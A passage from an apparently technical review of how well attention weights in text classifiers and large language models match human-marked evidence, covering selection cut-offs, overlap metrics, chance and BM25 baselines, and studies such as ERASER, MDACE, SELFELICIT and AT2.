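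Another rule takes the smallest set of units that holds 90% of the attention. Allchin used it alongside a fixed k because the evidence sets he compared with attention also varied in size. In the bridge passage, the top seven sentences hold 89%, so the set needs eight. It contains both evidence sentences, but so would 62% of possible sets of eight. A large 90% set shows that attention is spread out, but is weak evidence of whether the ranking is good. In Allchin's small models, these sets covered 13 to 15 of 32 blocks of text even when one block was enough for the answer.

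The last approach uses the model's behaviour to choose a length for each text. Chrysostomou and Aletras hide the top-ranked token, then the top two, and so on up to the standard length for the dataset, and measure how much the model's output changes each time. They keep the length that changes it most. To save time, they test lengths in steps of 2% of the text. The selections averaged 15 to 16% of the text in the three datasets with a standard length of 20%, and 7% in the one with a standard length of 10%.

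The sentences that cause the largest change when hidden are not necessarily sufficient evidence. Suppose the attention shares above belonged to the imagined model from earlier, which names the first country in the text if it can't identify the designer's birthplace. Hiding sentence 1 doesn't change its answer, "Portugal". Hiding sentences 1 and 3 changes the answer to "Austria", and hiding sentence 5 as well changes it back, because Portugal is then the only country left. With a limit of three sentences, the procedure would select {1, 3} and leave out sentence 7, the only one that mentions Portugal.

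All of these rules can select scattered units. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested selections limited to a single continuous stretch, which is easier to read. In the bridge passage, the shortest stretch with all the evidence runs from sentence 3 to sentence 7 and includes three sentences that a reader doesn't need.

### Scoring the overlap

Every common measure ignores some kind of error.

| Measure | Definition | Error it can hide |
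|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the selected units that are evidence | Missing evidence |
| Recall@k | Share of the evidence units that are in the top k | Irrelevant text in the selection |
| Hit@k | 1 if the top k contain at least one evidence unit, otherwise 0 | Everything missing after the first hit |
| IOU | Shared units divided by all units in either set | Whether the selection is too long or too short |
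| AUROC | Chance that a random evidence unit outranks a random other unit | Mistakes at the top of a long ranking |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Precision averaged over levels of recall | One evidence unit far down the ranking |
| Attention mass | Total share of attention on the evidence | An evidence unit with no attention |
| Span recall | Share of annotated spans with at least one selected token | Spans found only in part |
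| Span cover | Share of tokens selected, within the spans that were found | Spans missed altogether |
| Empty rate | Share of examples in which nothing was selected | Wrong selections |
| Full coverage | 1 if the selection includes every unit of at least one sufficient set, otherwise 0 | Irrelevant text in the selection |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, pairs each evidence unit with each non-evidence unit and measures how often the evidence unit ranks higher. The bridge passage has 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs. Among the non-evidence sentences, only sentence 1 ranks above sentence 3, and only sentences 1 and 5 rank above sentence 7. The evidence sentence therefore ranks higher in 13 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 13/16, or 0.81. In long texts, AUROC can be high even when several irrelevant sentences rank first. If a text has 100 sentences and the only evidence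 sentence ranks tenth, the AUROC is 90/99, or 0.91, even though nine irrelevant sentences rank above it.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends more on the top of the ranking. A common estimate averages the precision at each rank where an evidence unit appears. This gives 0.1 for the 100-sentence text. In the bridge passage, the evidence appears at ranks 2 and 4, where precision is 1/2 and 2/4, so the estimate is 0.50.

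Attention mass needs no cut-off or ranking. Yuan and colleagues compute it for each head as

mass = (1/T) Σ Σ a(t, j)

where a(t, j) is the attention from the t-th of T generated tokens to token j. The inner sum runs over the evidence tokens and the outer sum over the generated tokens. They then average over heads, layers and examples. The mass in the bridge passage is 0.22 + 0.08 = 0.30. It would still be 0.30 if sentence 3 had all of this attention and sentence 7 had none. It also depends on the sink, since dropping sentence 1 raises it to 0.43 without changing the order of the other sentences. Two models could therefore rank the evidence equally well and have quite different masses.

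Edin and colleagues used the two span measures together because each captures something the other misses. If the annotated span is "bilateral pleural effusions" and the model selects only "effusions", span recall counts the span as found, and span cover shows that the model selected a third of it. The empty rate should be read alongside them, but a threshold of zero would nearly eliminate empty selections by selecting everything.

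Full coverage is the only measure in the table that accounts for alternative evidence sets. In the version of the passage where {3, 10} is also sufficient, the top four sentences, {1, 3, 5, 7}, reach full coverage, but their recall against the combined list {3, 7, 10} is only 2/3. Full coverage ignores surplus text, so selecting the whole passage always achieves it. Reporting the smallest k that reaches full coverage is more informative.

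The table below shows how the two corrections change the results for the original passage. The last column gives the average for a random order of all ten sentences.

| | Original ranking | Sentence 1 dropped | Attention per word | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Recall@2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Smallest k with full coverage | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7.3 |
| AUROC | 13/16 (0.81) | 13/14 (0.93) | 13/16 (0.81) | 0.50 |
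| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Judged by Hit@1 alone, the same attention weights could count as a failure or a success, depending on the correction. Recall@2 is the same for all three rankings because sentence 3 is always in the top two and sentence 7 never is. Dividing by length improves Hit@1 and AUPRC, leaves AUROC unchanged, and increases the number of top-ranked sentences needed to cover all the evidence from four to five.

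### When all the evidence is needed together

Recall gives credit for each evidence unit separately. This is reasonable when each unit supports the answer by itself, as with repeated mentions of an illness in a medical record. In the bridge passage, though, a selection with only one of the two evidence sentences has a recall of 0.5, even though a reader couldn't answer the question from it.

Average recall can hide how often a ranking finds all the evidence a question needs. Suppose each question needs two evidence sentences. One ranking finds both for half of the questions and neither for the rest, while another always finds exactly one. Both have an average recall of 0.5, but the first finds enough evidence to answer half of the questions and the second never does. The gap between recall and full coverage also widens as the number of evidence units grows. If a method finds each unit 80%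 of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three units in a set only 51% of the time (0.8³).

Real errors are rarely independent, as one of Allchin's experiments shows. He trained a small network to imitate a model's attention and select three blocks out of 32. The questions required following a chain of three records. For one model, the network always selected the first and last records and never the middle one, so its average recall was 2/3 even though it never found the whole chain. When the model could see only the selected blocks, it answered 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 99% when a different network, trained on the known evidence, selected all three records. The model probably got some of the 37% right by copying values from the last record.

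For multi-hop questions, full coverage should be the main score, with recall as a supplement. Recall helps identify which part of the evidence is missing, especially if researchers report it separately for each step of the chain, as Allchin did.

### Chance and word overlap

A score means little without knowing what a ranking would get by luck. If a text has n units, m of them evidence, a random selection of k units has an average recall of k/n. Its chance of full coverage is

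C(n − m, k − m) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two evidence sentences out of ten, Recall@2 averages 0.2 by chance, but full coverage at k = 2 has a chance of only 1/45, since just one of the 45 possible pairs is right. At k = 4, the chance is already 2/15. Corrections change these levels too. Dropping sentence 1 leaves nine sentences and raises the chance of a correct first place from 0.20 to 0.22.

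One passage also shows very little, because a random ranking of its ten sentences would reach an AUROC of 13/16 or better 13% of the time (in 6 of the 45 possible placements of the evidence). Researchers need many passages to rule out chance.

Beating chance is a low bar, because evidence tends to share words with the question. For the bridge question, sentences can be ranked by how many of its content words ("country", "designer", "bridge" and "born") they contain. Sentences 1, 3 and 8 contain "bridge", sentences 5 and 7 contain "born", and the other five contain none of the words. Each evidence sentence ranks above five of the non-evidence sentences and ties with three. Counting a tie as half a win, the AUROC is 13/16, the same as for the attention ranking, even though the word count uses no information from the model.

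BM25, a standard search-engine formula, refines this count. Each word a unit shares with the question adds to the unit's score. Rare words add more, each repetition of a word adds less, and long units are marked down. If attention ranks the human evidence no better than BM25 does, its match with that evidence may come entirely from words the evidence shares with the question, which a model could attend to without connecting the sentences.

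Cheng and colleagues reported both baselines on 3,279 questions. Random ranking had a Hit@1 of 9.9%, a Recall@5 of 22.4% and an AUROC of 50.8%. BM25 had a Hit@1 of 39.2%, a Recall@5 of 54.9% and an AUROC of 78.2%. BM25's AUROC is close to that of the bridge example, but its top-ranked item was wrong for most questions.

BM25, which ranks by word matching, had a Hit@1 of 73.2% on MultiRC, a set of reading comprehension questions about short passages, but 20.6% on HotpotQA. Random ranking got 20.4% on MultiRC and 5.5% on HotpotQA. An attention ranking with a Hit@1 of 50% would be well above chance on both datasets, but far better than BM25 on HotpotQA and far worse on MultiRC.

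## Comparisons in text classifiers

A text classifier assigns a text one or more labels from a fixed list, such as "positive" for a restaurant review or "pneumonia" for a hospital record. Many classifiers have a separate attention layer just before the output. An encoder turns each token into a vector, the attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model computes the label from that average. Researchers can use the weights from this one layer instead of choosing among hundreds of attention heads.

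In studies from 2019 and 2020, the encoder was often a recurrent network, an older design that processes a text one token at a time and updates a running summary. The vector for each token is the summary at that point, so it also contains information from earlier tokens. A large attention weight on a word can therefore reflect information from elsewhere in the text, as in a transformer.

### Reviews and single sentences

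In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to read Yelp reviews, decide whether each was positive or negative, then highlight the words that indicated that sentiment. Three people marked each of 5,000 reviews. The researchers trained attention-based recurrent networks on reviews of 50, 100 or 200 words and computed the AUROC of the attention weights against each set of human marks. They also scored people's marks against each other.

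| Review length | Network that reads forwards | Network that reads in both directions | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.57–0.59 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.73–0.75 |
| 100 words | 0.57–0.59 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.71–0.74 |
| 200 words | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.69–0.71 |

On short reviews, the two-way network's attention agreed with people's marks almost as well as people agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favors the network, because a person's marks are yes-or-no, so all the unmarked words tie, which lowers the human score. The network did best on the most obvious evidence, the words that all three people had marked, with an AUROC of 0.79 on 50-word reviews.

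The forward network was almost as accurate as the two-way network, at 91% against 93% on 50-word reviews, but its attention matched the human marks much less well. In negative reviews, its attention picked out 2.28 positive words for every negative one, compared with 0.20 for people and 0.19 for the two-way network. The forward network could hardly have classified so many reviews correctly from those positive words alone, so the words' vectors probably also contained information from earlier words. When a forward network reaches "good" in "not good", for example, it has already processed "not".

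In *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, Stevens and Su (2020) trained BERT to classify whether a sentence from a scientific paper needed editing. They took professional editors' changes as the human evidence, so nobody had to annotate it afterwards. They used 1,321 sentences in which the editor had corrected a misspelling, such as "descripted", and 6,741 in which the editor had only deleted text.

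A misspelled word is enough to show a reader that a sentence needs editing. Stevens and Su treat deleted words as sufficient too, but this is doubtful. In one example the editor cut "must note that we", and a reader who saw only these words could not tell that anything was wrong.

For the attention ranking, the researchers summed the final layer's weights over heads, using the weights from the special token at the start of the sentence, whose vector feeds the classifier. They compared this with a ranking by gradient × input. The gradient measures how much the output would change if a token's input vector changed slightly, and multiplying it by the vector estimates the token's contribution. The table shows how often the top-ranked word was the evidence, and the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the evidence words fill the top places and falls as they move down.

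| Ranking | Misspellings: reciprocal rank | Misspellings: top word correct | Deletions: reciprocal rank | Deletions: top word correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.84 | 76% | 0.56 | 41% |
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | 33% | 0.19 | 7% |
| Gradient × input, ignoring the sign | 0.70 | 58% | 0.31 | 13% |

Attention performed clearly better, although much of its lead on misspellings came from how signs were handled. When signs are kept, a word that strongly lowers the output ranks at the bottom. The top-word figures for deletions are low partly because every deletion of several words counts as a miss.

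Stevens and Su did not test whether hiding the evidence changed BERT's answer. Hiding a misspelled word probably often would, since the misspelling is usually the main reason the sentence needed editing. That inference does not depend on the attention weights, and it is weaker for deletions, where an awkward phrase may affect the whole sentence.

### Long articles

Attention matched human evidence much less well in reports of clinical trials. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Evidence Inference dataset, whose articles average about 4,200 tokens. Each question names a treatment, an alternative and an outcome, and asks whether the treatment significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not significantly change the outcome. Doctors answered the questions and marked the supporting passages.

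The researchers put an attention layer on top of a recurrent network. In one version the attention weights depended only on the article, and in another they also depended on the question. They trained each version with and without first pretraining the attention layer to pick out the tokens the doctors had marked.

| Attention weights depend on | AUROC | Attention mass on evidence | F1 of the answers |
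|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.76 | 4.7% | 0.51 |
| Article, with pretraining | 0.88 | 12.9% | 0.51 |
| Article and question | 0.71 | 5.9% | 0.51 |
| Article and question, with pretraining | 0.84 | 12.5% | 0.52 |

Even the pretrained models put less than 14% of their attention on the evidence, and the other 87% or so went to vectors at other positions. But the evidence is a small part of each article. In ERASER's version of the dataset, a random ranking has an AUPRC of 0.014, which is roughly the share of tokens that are evidence. The pretrained models therefore put about nine times as much attention on the evidence as the 1.4% it would get if attention were spread evenly.

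The AUROC figures overstate how well attention identifies the evidence for a particular question. Weights that depend only on the article are the same for every question about it, yet 67% of the articles have questions with different answers. These weights still had a higher AUROC than weights that depended on the question. The attention layer had probably learned to find sentences that report results of any kind, which helps with ranking but does not identify the sentence that answers a given question.

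The low attention mass may also accurately reflect how little the models used the evidence. A network that received only the question reached an F1 of 0.47, so the best model gained only about five points from the article. A network that received only the passages the doctors marked reached 0.74. Those passages contained useful evidence, but for many questions the model's answer may have depended mostly on the names of the treatments and the outcome. In those cases, attention that matched the doctors' marks would have been a misleading explanation of the model's answer.

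DeYoung and colleagues extended the comparison to all seven ERASER datasets. They ranked tokens by attention, gradients, and LIME, and also at random. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. The classifiers had an attention layer on top of a recurrent network, and for the five datasets with shorter texts, the recurrent network was on top of BERT.

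They also measured what happened when they removed text. If p(x) is the probability the model gives its original answer for input x, then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top-ranked tokens)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top-ranked tokens alone)

A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. The researchers averaged each score over several cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens. Each cell below gives AUPRC against human evidence, then comprehensiveness.

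| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.51 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.53 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.07 / 0.00 |
| Film reviews | 0.42 / 0.13 | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.06 |
| FEVER | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.06 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
| MultiRC | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.22 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.03 |
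| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.61 / 0.08 | 0.59 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.59 / 0.07 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.40 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.08 |

Attention had the highest AUPRC on five of the seven datasets, but lower comprehensiveness than gradients and LIME on all seven. DeYoung and colleagues took this as support for earlier findings that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

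The evidence that attention is unfaithful here is stronger than the evidence that it is plausible. Attention's two big leads in area under the precision-recall curve, on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, may come from the way the area was calculated. If a method gives every token the same score, the curve has only two points, and the area under a straight line between them is (1 + e)/2, where e is the share of tokens that are evidence. This formula gives 0.507 for Evidence Inference and 0.537 for BoolQ, and the reported figures for attention are 0.506 and 0.525. Attention's comprehensiveness on both datasets was also close to that of a random ranking. The weights may therefore have been nearly uniform. On the three other datasets where attention came first, it led the next-best ranking by between 0.01 and 0.03.

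Removal scores have weaknesses too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised attention's comprehensiveness on Evidence Inference from 0.13 to 0.61 without changing the predictions' F1.

### Attention and gradients in medical coding

Edin and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on MDACE, where professional coders had marked sufficient evidence for each billing code. Their classifier had a transformer encoder trained on biomedical articles and clinical notes, followed by an attention layer with a separate learned query for each code. Each code, such as the one for pneumonia or high blood pressure, therefore had its own weights over the record.

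The researchers noticed that attention and gradients often disagreed about which tokens mattered, and that the two methods rarely failed in the same places. They combined them in a method called AttInGrad, which gives token n the following score for code j:

s(j, n) = A(j, n) × ‖X(n) ⊙ ∂f(j)/∂X(n)‖

Here A(j, n) is the attention weight, X(n) is the token's input vector and f(j) is the model's output for the code. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element, and the bars give the length of the result. The attention weight applies to the final layer, where each vector already contains information from other tokens. The gradient traces the output back through all the layers to the original token.

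AttInGrad multiplies a token's attention weight by its gradient score, so a token needs a reasonably high value on both to rank near the top. Suppose a comma has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.05, "pneumonia" has 0.20 and 0.40, and "patient" has 0.01 and 0.50. Attention alone would rank the comma first, and gradients alone would rank "patient" first. AttInGrad ranks "pneumonia" first because the products are 0.015 for the comma, 0.080 for "pneumonia" and 0.005 for "patient".

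The comparison included three other gradient-based or mixed methods and one that uses attention from every layer. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares how active each part of the network is on the real input and on a blank one. AttGrad multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace information back to the input tokens.

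The results below are averages over ten training runs of the standard model, which was not trained on the coders' marks. For the removal scores, Edin and colleagues hid up to 100 of the top-ranked tokens, or hid everything else, and divided the drop in the model's output by the original output.

| Method | F1 with human evidence | Recall@5 | Empty rate | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
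|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6% | 40.3% | 21.1% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | 31.6% | 36.9% | 9.5% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9% | 37.1% | 5.2% | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2% | 36.1% | 9.1% | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| AttGrad | 34.8% | 38.4% | 16.0% | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5% | 44.9% | 3.0% | 0.86 | 0.22 |
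| Random | 0.4% | 0.2% | 64.7% | 0.03 | 0.92 |

AttInGrad agreed best with the coders and had the highest comprehensiveness, while the gradient methods did slightly better on sufficiency. It also came close to the 42.2% that plain attention reached in a model trained on the coders' marks.

Methods that hide text were too slow for the full comparison. LIME and a related method, KernelSHAP, took about 45 minutes per record, so the researchers tested them on one trained model and measured only their overlap with human evidence. On that model, AttInGrad had an F1 of 39.9%, attention 38.3%, LIME 36.1%, hiding one token at a time 32.9%, and KernelSHAP 21.5%.

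Plain attention was much more faithful here than in ERASER. Hiding the tokens it ranked highest removed most of the model's output for the code, and it scored higher on comprehensiveness than the gradient methods. The two studies calculated their scores differently, so the sizes aren't comparable, but the methods also ranked in a different order.

Attention's weaker result on sufficiency may be related to punctuation, where the encoder may store information about nearby words. That information is lost when a test keeps a comma but hides the diagnosis next to it. Setting the scores of punctuation and similar tokens to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5% to 40.2% and AttInGrad's from 41.5% to 42.4%. This cut AttInGrad's lead over attention by more than half, so much of the benefit of multiplying by gradients probably comes from ranking such tokens lower.

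### How near the misses were

An F1 of around 40% does not show whether a selection is one word too long or in the wrong part of the record, so Beckh and colleagues sorted AttInGrad's selections into five categories.

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Exact | The selected tokens are the same as the annotated ones |
| Proximate | Every annotated span has at least one selected token, and any other selected tokens are within ten tokens of the evidence |
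| Partial | Some tokens match, but the selection misses a span or includes a token further away |
| No match | The selection and the evidence share no tokens |
| Empty | No token scored above the threshold |

The researchers examined 586 cases from the MDACE test records. The best model, trained on the coders' annotations, found at least one correct token in about 80% of them. The few exact matches tended to be well-defined terms such as "anemia" or "osteoarthritis". The 80% figure is generous because one fragment of a word counts as a match and because the researchers had picked the training run with the best explanation scores.

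However, many of the apparent failures were reasonable selections. Two of the researchers compared the selected and annotated words in every case with no match. They judged the words equivalent in 46% of these cases for the best model and 53% for a model trained without the coders' marks. If this judgement is right, the best model found acceptable wording in nearly nine cases out of ten. But the two researchers had only basic medical knowledge and ignored the context of the words, so some of the selections they accepted may refer to a relative's illness or to a condition that a doctor had ruled out.

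Some selections also included drugs, such as "acyclovir" alongside "shingles". Beckh and colleagues doubted that a drug should count as the main evidence for a diagnosis, since doctors can prescribe the same drug for several conditions. A model may still have learned to rely on the drug's name, and highlighting the name would then accurately explain how the model chose the code, even though that way of choosing is questionable.

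### A larger mismatch in newer records

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, found far less overlap. They created a dataset of 150 hospital discharge summaries using ICD-10, the newer version of the diagnosis codes. An annotator with a medical degree marked everything that supported each code, including drugs and indirect mentions. Each summary has about 36 marked spans, averaging 5.4 tokens. Both figures are more than twice those for MDACE.

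The researchers took the 200 tokens with the most attention from each of three classifiers and compared them with the marks. CAML uses a convolutional network, which combines each word with its near neighbours, LAAT uses a recurrent network, and PLM-ICD uses a transformer similar to the one in Edin and colleagues' study. In that order, their F1 scores were 3.1%, 5.0% and 4.3%. When the same words elsewhere in the document also counted, the scores rose to 6.5%, 7.2% and 8.8%. When asked to select evidence, the language model Gemini 2 Flash scored 30.1% and 37.3% on the same two measures.

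The cut-off explains much of this. Each code has about 13 evidence tokens on average, so even a perfect ranking would have an F1 of about 12% if cut at 200 tokens per code, and about 42% if cut at 50. In a separate test on the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD's top 50 tokens had an F1 between 8% and 10%, so a large mismatch remained. Edin and colleagues instead chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on annotated records, which makes their selections much shorter.

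Agreement between the annotators also limits how well a model could be expected to perform. When a second annotator marked some of the codes in 13 summaries, the two annotators' marks matched with an F1 of 53% for tokens and 32% for whole spans.

When Li, Schlegel and colleagues kept only PLM-ICD's 200 most attended tokens, about 11 to 16% of the text, the precision of its top predictions fell by about 10% for the 50 most common codes and 25% for the full list. Most of the information the model needed was therefore in text that overlapped very little with the human marks. But 200 tokens far exceed a minimal set, and the evidence could be a small part of them. Showing that the model can predict codes without the words people marked would require a test with much shorter selections.

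### Why the results differ

A classifier can learn to recognise some evidence directly, such as a misspelled word or the name of a disease, because it supports the label wherever it appears. Evidence in a trial report is harder to find because the same sentence can be evidence for one question and irrelevant to the next, so the model has to connect it with the treatments and the outcome in the question.

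Longer texts usually contain a smaller share of evidence, which lowers F1 and attention mass even if the ranking is equally good. People marked 10 to 12 words in the 50-word reviews, more than a fifth of the text, compared with about 1.4% in the trial reports. AUROC does not depend on this share, but the two-way network's AUROC fell from about 0.69 to 0.61 as the reviews grew from 50 to 200 words. Sen and colleagues point out that longer reviews more often contain conflicting opinions. Agreement between people also fell, but only by about 0.04.

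Document length may also partly explain why attention matched human evidence better in the hospital records than in the trial reports. The documents in MDACE average around 2,000 words, according to Beckh and colleagues, and the trial reports are about twice as long. The attention layer may have helped as well, since it has a query for each code that can learn which words go with that code. The training sets also differed in size. Edin and colleagues trained on more than 47,000 records, each with several codes, while Lehman and colleagues trained on about 8,200 questions.

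The overlap between attention and human evidence also depends on where the encoder stores information, which can change without affecting accuracy. Across Edin and colleagues' ten training runs, the standard deviation was 0.3 percentage points for the model's coding F1 and 5.3 points for this overlap, compared with 1.2 for gradient × input. Runs with more punctuation among the top five tokens had less overlap. They suggest that the position of the information varies by chance because nothing in training rewards the encoder for keeping it at the original word. A comparison based on one trained model could therefore give a misleading result for the whole design.

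The choice of layer also affects how closely attention matches human evidence. SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, was better than BERT at recognising sentences with misspellings, but its final-layer attention matched the editors' changes less well, with a reciprocal rank of 0.74 against 0.84 for BERT. SciBERT's earlier layers attended strongly to the misspelled words. Stevens and Su think that those layers had already processed the errors, so the final layer attended to a separator token that has no useful content.

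Average scores combine correct and incorrect predictions. BERT's attention had a reciprocal rank of 0.90 on misspellings when the model correctly classified the sentence as needing editing, and 0.72 when it didn't. For deletions, the figures were 0.68 and 0.39. In medical coding, attention's F1 was 39.6% for codes that the model predicted and 27.7% for codes that it missed. Low scores for missed codes are unsurprising, because the annotators marked evidence for codes that the model did not predict.

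MDACE may contain many such cases because its coders recoded the records from scratch. Li, Schlegel and colleagues found that the new codes overlapped with the original ones by only 37% per document on average, and the models had learned mainly from the original codes. A higher match on correct predictions is also weak evidence that the model used the same text as a person, because some texts may have both an obvious label and obvious evidence.

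## Comparisons in large language models

For large language models, the choice of attention heads and readout position can affect the result more than the choice of model. Using the same model and questions, Cheng and colleagues found annotated evidence at the top of the ranking for 15.6% of questions with one method of reading the attention and 90.3% with another.

The order of the prompt limits where useful attention can appear. Prompts usually put the document before the question, so the vectors at the document's tokens do not depend on the question. When a model processes sentence 7 of the bridge passage, it has not yet reached the question about the designer's birthplace. Attention that picks out sentence 7 for this question can only come from later tokens, such as those of the question, the formatting after it or the answer.

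### Reading the later layers

*SELFELICIT* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) measures attention from the position that produces the first token of the answer. It averages this attention over the heads in each layer, the tokens of each sentence, and the deeper half of the layers, then keeps every sentence that scores at least half as much as the highest-scoring one. The method needs no training, but one strongly attended sentence raises the threshold for all the others. With the invented weights for the bridge passage, it would select sentences 1 and 3 and miss sentence 7.

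The choice of layers made a large difference for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. The AUROC was 0.59 for the first quarter of the layers, 0.75 for the second, 0.92 for the third and 0.91 for the last. Averaging over all layers gave 0.89, so including the early layers lowered the AUROC only slightly.

Across three models, the AUROC on HotpotQA, where people marked the evidence, ranged from 0.85 to 0.91. Liu and colleagues also report results for three other datasets, but there they counted a sentence as evidence if it contained a correct answer. In the bridge passage, this rule would mark sentence 7 because it mentions Portugal, but not sentence 3, which a reader also needs.

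The deeper layers attended more to the evidence than to other sentences even when the model answered incorrectly. One question asked which South Australian city the cricketer Walter Giffen's suburb belonged to. The model answered "Norwood", although it had attended strongly to the sentence stating that Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide. When the researchers put markers around the sentences selected by attention and told the model that they were important, it answered "Adelaide". On HotpotQA, such markers raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of exact answers from 58.9% to 68.5%. With markers around the entire text, the share was 60.7%.

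The same method, averaging the later layers, works badly on some other models. In Cheng and colleagues' version of the test, it ranked an annotated sentence first for only 4.0% of the HotpotQA questions with Gemma-4-31B-it, below the 5.5% for a random ranking. It reached 41.3% with Jeff-1.1-Qwen-4B, a small model fine-tuned to choose between fixed answers. The prompts, questions and some details of the calculation differed from those in the original study, so the model may not be the only cause. Still, researchers can't assume the method will work on a new model without checking it.

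### Finding the heads that retrieve

Another approach is to read only a few specialised heads. Wu and colleagues identified what they called retrieval heads by hiding a short answer in a long irrelevant text and asking the model for it. For each answer token the model generated, they checked whether a head gave its largest weight to the same token in the hidden passage. The head's score is the share of the answer's tokens for which it did, so a head that did this for four of five tokens scores 0.8.

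This test only finds heads that help to copy text word for word. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, wanted heads that find relevant text even if the answer paraphrases it. They score head h on document d as

r(h, d) = (1/|q|) Σ Σ α(t, s)

where α is the head's attention weight, t runs over the |q| tokens of the question and s over the tokens of the document. They computed this for documents that contain the evidence, using 70 questions about long conversations, and kept the 16 heads with the highest averages. To rank new passages, they average r over these heads and subtract the score each passage gets when the question is just "N/A". The subtraction removes attention that a passage receives whatever the question is, including attention caused by a sink.

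They then compared different sets of heads on LongMemEval, a test of memory in long conversations, with questions they had not used to choose the heads. The table gives recall for the relevant messages.

| Heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| All heads | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| 16 retrieval heads | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| 16 query-focused heads | 85.6% | 83.2% |

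BM25 reached 57.5%, about the same as random heads. The recall of an existing method that uses every head fell from 78.2% with Llama-3.1-8B to 45.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version, while that of the query-focused heads fell from 85.6% to 77.5%.

Only 8 of the top 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were the same under both tests. The query-focused selection was fairly stable, since at least 50 of the top 64 heads were the same across three separate samples of 128 questions. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the top 32 query-focused heads, the model almost completely failed to find hidden answers, whereas switching off 32 ordinary retrieval heads did much less damage. This is good evidence that the model needs the query-focused heads for retrieval in general, but it does not show that the passage they rank first determined any particular answer.

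A model can also find the right passages and still answer badly. For claims about whole books, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ranked 94.6% of the relevant chapters in its top five, but judged only 24.4% of the claims correctly from those five chapters. The 70-billion-parameter model found 98.2% of the relevant chapters and judged 74.1% of the claims correctly.

The heads in this method match labelled evidence partly because the researchers chose them for attending to labelled documents. The method's units, whole messages and chapters, are also much larger than minimal sufficient evidence.

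### Learning a weight for each head

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method for finding the text that influenced a model's output. AT2 chooses heads without evidence labels. It scores each unit with the weighted sum over heads given earlier, using attention averaged over the tokens of the generated answer.

The training works as follows:

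1. The model answers a question about a text.
2. The researchers hide each token of the text with a probability of one half and record how likely the model now is to produce its original answer. They do this 32 times for each text.
3. For each of these versions, they add up the scores of the tokens that remain visible. The sum is a prediction of how likely the answer still is.
4. They adjust the head weights until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the answer.

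With 2,000 training texts, this takes 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text afterwards takes less time than one more run.

An example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues shows why heads need different weights. Phi-3.5-mini listed three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards, from a report of an American football match. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to these distances in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. The average over all heads was highest for an apparently arbitrary token.

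Averaging attention across heads predicted the effects of hiding text poorly for this model. AT2 predicted them about as well as a method that masks each text in many different ways and fits new scores to the results. Weights learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as weights learned from the task itself, which suggests that the useful heads are similar across tasks.

None of this training uses human judgements, so AT2's scores should match annotated evidence only to the extent that the model's answers depend on the text people would mark.

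### Evidence in single-pass decision models

Cheng and colleagues applied several of these methods to decision models, also called System One models, to test how well the methods find the evidence that people marked. A decision model reads a document, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability in a single pass, without generating text. Jeff-1.1-Large, for example, is a version of Gemma-4-31B-it fine-tuned for such decisions. The 3,279 test questions come from seven datasets with human-marked evidence.

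The simplest method that reruns the model on altered text is leave-one-out. It deletes one unit at a time and scores unit j by

d(j) = p(full text) − p(text without unit j)

where p is the probability of the model's original answer. This takes one extra run for every unit. ContextCite instead deletes random halves of the text 128 times for each question and fits a linear model to the results.

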